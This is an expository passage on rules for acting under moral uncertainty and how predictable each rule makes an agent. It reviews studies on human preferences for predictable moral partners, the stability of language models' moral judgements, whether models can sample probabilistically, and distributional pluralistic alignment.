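An observer needs less information to predict an agent that follows My Favourite Theory, because they only need to know which view the agent gives the most credence. In the example, the observer could underestimate T1 and overestimate T2 by almost ten percentage points each and still predict A. But when the two views are close, a small mistake can make the prediction wrong. If T1 has 39% of the agent's credence and T2 has 41%, an observer who believes the reverse will be wrong every time. Under the sampling rule, the same mistake lowers the observer's accuracy from 41% to 39%.

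| Rule | Best chance of guessing the next act | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with a new draw each time | 50% | The credences and each view's best option |
| Sampling, with one draw kept and disclosed | 100% | The view drawn and its best option |
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | The leading view, its best option and how the agent counts views |
| Expected value | 100% | The credences, the values and the exchange rates |
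| Maximin | 100% | The views the agent admits and their values on a shared scale |

Under maximin, the observer can ignore the exact credences but must know which moral views the agent considers. An observer who knows the three main views perfectly could still be wrong every time if the agent also considers a view with 0.1% credence.

Jacobs and Heitzig concede that randomising can make an agent harder to coordinate with. This happens even when agents agree about morality. If two agents have the credences in the example and draw separately, they choose the same option only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. They could solve this by sharing a single draw, but they would have to arrange it in advance.

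### Whether people prefer predictable partners

In *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners*, Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2020) tested whether predictability affects how moral a person seems. Participants read about characters who could each sacrifice one person to save five, for example by pushing that person in front of a trolley. One character made the sacrifice, and another did nothing and let the five come to harm. Participants rated the character who made the sacrifice as less predictable and less moral.

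*Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that the published version covered six studies with 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani people in Papua. The Dani participants read about a falling tree because they were unfamiliar with trolleys. When the researchers made the character who sacrificed one person seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred the one who did nothing. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021), the effects remained after the researchers controlled for how typical the behaviour seemed.

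Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't*, found a similar preference when people compared wrongdoers, in six studies with 2,646 participants. Participants judged someone who committed an assault for no understandable reason to be less moral than someone who committed the same assault and also a theft, but for a familiar bad reason. Walker and colleagues write that participants also found the first person less predictable.

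These results suggest that people would distrust an agent that redraws its moral view by lottery, but the evidence is indirect. No one in the stories made choices by lottery, and participants' idea of predictability included being consistent, reliable and easy to understand. An agent that explained its lottery might seem less strange than someone who attacks a stranger for no reason. Turpin told Kara-Yakoubian that the studies covered only killing for a greater good, so they don't show how people judge unpredictable kindness.

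The results also pose a problem for the expected-value rule. A person who sacrifices one to save five may be following a fixed rule with no randomness in it. Turpin suggests that such people seem unpredictable because others suspect that a large enough offer would make them break a deal. An agent that weighs stakes would indeed break a deal for a large enough offer, and outsiders who don't know its exchange rates can't tell how large that offer must be.

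### How steady language models are on moral questions

People who ask today's language models for moral advice face a similar forecasting problem, although nobody designed those models to follow one of these rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each conflict to four models, three times per model. GPT-4.1's verdict varied across the three attempts on about 4% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3's on about 13%.

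Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than could change if the same question were asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23%. Across all the edits, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. A forecaster can therefore expect to do well on clear cases and badly on close ones.

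Other tests of repetition give a wide range of results:

- Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about 100 scenarios, three times each. In any one configuration, the verdict varied on at most seven scenarios. Three of the five models ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the chance from the choice of words.
- *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare questions to 19 model configurations ten times each. The typical configuration gave its most common rating 63–84% of the time, depending on the question.
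- *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran 576 combinations of model and dilemma 100 times each. The answer never changed in 52% of them, with a low of 33% for Mistral Large and a high of 64% for GPT-4o.

Moral questions aren't unusually unstable. *ABHBench* (2026) found that every model it tested was more stable on moral choices than on other choices.

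Models are less steady when they have to act on a real dilemma. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a customer of a financial service asked about its data policies, and the model could either answer directly or follow an instruction to send a link. The researchers wrote five versions with the same facts in different words, and ran each 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. They measured predictability with a score they call decisiveness, which for a single level is

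1 − 4p(1 − p),

where p is the share of runs in which the model takes a given action. The score is 1 if the model always or never takes the action and 0 if it does so half the time. Six of the nine models scored below 0.2 on the data-policy task, which at a single level means that p is between about 28% and 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered directly and Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction 85–90% of the time, so both were fairly predictable although they usually did opposite things.

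Wording affected the answers even more than chance did. For eight of the nine models, the share of runs giving a particular answer changed by more than 50 percentage points between wordings in at least one scenario, and the largest change was 99 points. Madur's models were much less sensitive to wording, and each configuration gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, whereas Libert and colleagues picked dilemmas with two defensible answers.

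An observer can also get more consistent answers by asking a model to rate actions instead of asking yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) analysed 1.35 million answers from ten models to 20 dilemmas. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. Newer models weren't consistently better. But when models rated each action on a scale, their judgements stayed fairly stable across 24 forms of the question, and decisions they wrote in their own words closely matched these ratings. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the yes-or-no format.

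Developers can train models to give steadier answers, but those answers aren't necessarily better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained to argue decisively changed its verdict when the options were reordered 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before the training. It still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44%, down from 45%).

Disclosing a moral view is also of limited use if the agent applies it inconsistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. Answers under the same ethical school contradicted each other in up to 78% of comparisons. Some of these contradictions may have been reasonable, because the questions differed slightly in emphasis. Still, an observer who knew only the school would often have guessed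 the answer wrong.

### Random answers and draws from credences

A model's choices can vary for reasons other than moral uncertainty, so choosing A in 50 runs out of 100 doesn't show that it has 50% credence in T1 and is following the sampling rule. Libert and colleagues describe a test in which raising the temperature, a software setting, from 0 to 0.6 increased the share of runs in which DeepSeek V3.1 engaged in simulated insider trading from 5.3% to 53.3%, without any new moral evidence.

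There is a way to check whether random choices could come from drawing a ranking. Suppose an agent judges x worse than y in 90% of cases, and y worse than z in 90%. If it draws a complete ranking each time, at most 10% of draws can fail to put x above y, and at most 10% can fail to put y above z. At least 80% must therefore put x above z. In general,

P(x above z) ≥ P(x above y) + P(y above z) − 1.

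Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a stricter version of this test to five models. They described wrongs that violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, and asked the models which of two wrongs was worse. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of repeating the question. They tested each model at six levels of severity and with two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices in total.

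Only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with drawing from any mixture of rankings. The model followed a single ranking at least half the time in 36 sets, but did so at least 90% of the time in only eight. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way the model failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to draw from a mixture of rankings. Averaging hid the inconsistency, so a regular long-run mix is poor evidence that an agent is sampling moral views.

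The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made them more consistent. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that a model was sampling moral views, since a model that sampled rankings based on something else would pass too.

Telling a model to sample may not work either. In *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025), models told to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise answered "0" almost every time. In a genetics task, they correctly calculated that they should choose one gene 40% of the time, but almost never chose it. A model told to follow T1, T2 and T3 with the credences in the numerical example might therefore choose A every time, as it would under My Favourite Theory. Results with three options were less regular, though, so this prediction isn't reliable. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the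 same gap between stating a probability and producing it.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found similar biases in models told to choose evenly among four computer servers. However, strong models could turn a random number supplied from outside into a draw with the right probabilities. A designer who wants an agent to sample should therefore make the draw outside the model, and can then also record and disclose the result.

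### Matching the spread of human views

Some researchers want a model's answers to vary in proportion to human opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50% of the population would choose A, 30% B and 20% C, the model should give those answers at the same rates. This resembles the sampling rule, with shares of people in place of credences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) equates matching these shares exactly with random dictatorship, the voting method that draws one ballot at random and follows it.

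The proposal suits a researcher simulating a survey, who needs to forecast the mix of answers. It suits a person seeking advice much less well, because with these shares, two friends who ask the same question would get conflicting answers 62% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that each person still receives a single confident answer, so no one conversation shows the variety. It adds that a model shouldn't tell a tenth of its users that the Earth is flat just because a tenth of people believe it. The same applies to ethics if moral views can be mistaken. The share of people who hold a view may be evidence for it, but it isn't the same as the credence the view deserves.

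Somebody must also choose which population's opinions to use. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general chatbot should match, and warn that a chatbot matched to a population would repeat harmful opinions more often if they were more common in that population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that inequality shapes the opinions a survey records, so copying them can reproduce old exclusions while appearing neutral.

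Even when the population is agreed, the right frequencies are hard to find. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they are uncertain because they come from samples of people, and warns that varied answers may reflect a model's unsupported uncertainty rather than real disagreement among people. Developers often learn preferences by asking people to compare two options at a time, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that this can't always reveal how many people favour each option. Suppose half of one population ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, while half of a second population ranks them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Both populations tie on every pair of options, but a is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026)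 instead trains models on surveys that record the full spread of answers to each question.

Matching the spread of views also ignores how much people care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. Across the paper's four datasets, the loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average.

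Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also describe Overton pluralism, an alternative in which the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. Someone asking for advice would then know what kind of answer to expect and could weigh the views themselves. An agent that has to act can also describe every view, but it must still choose one option.
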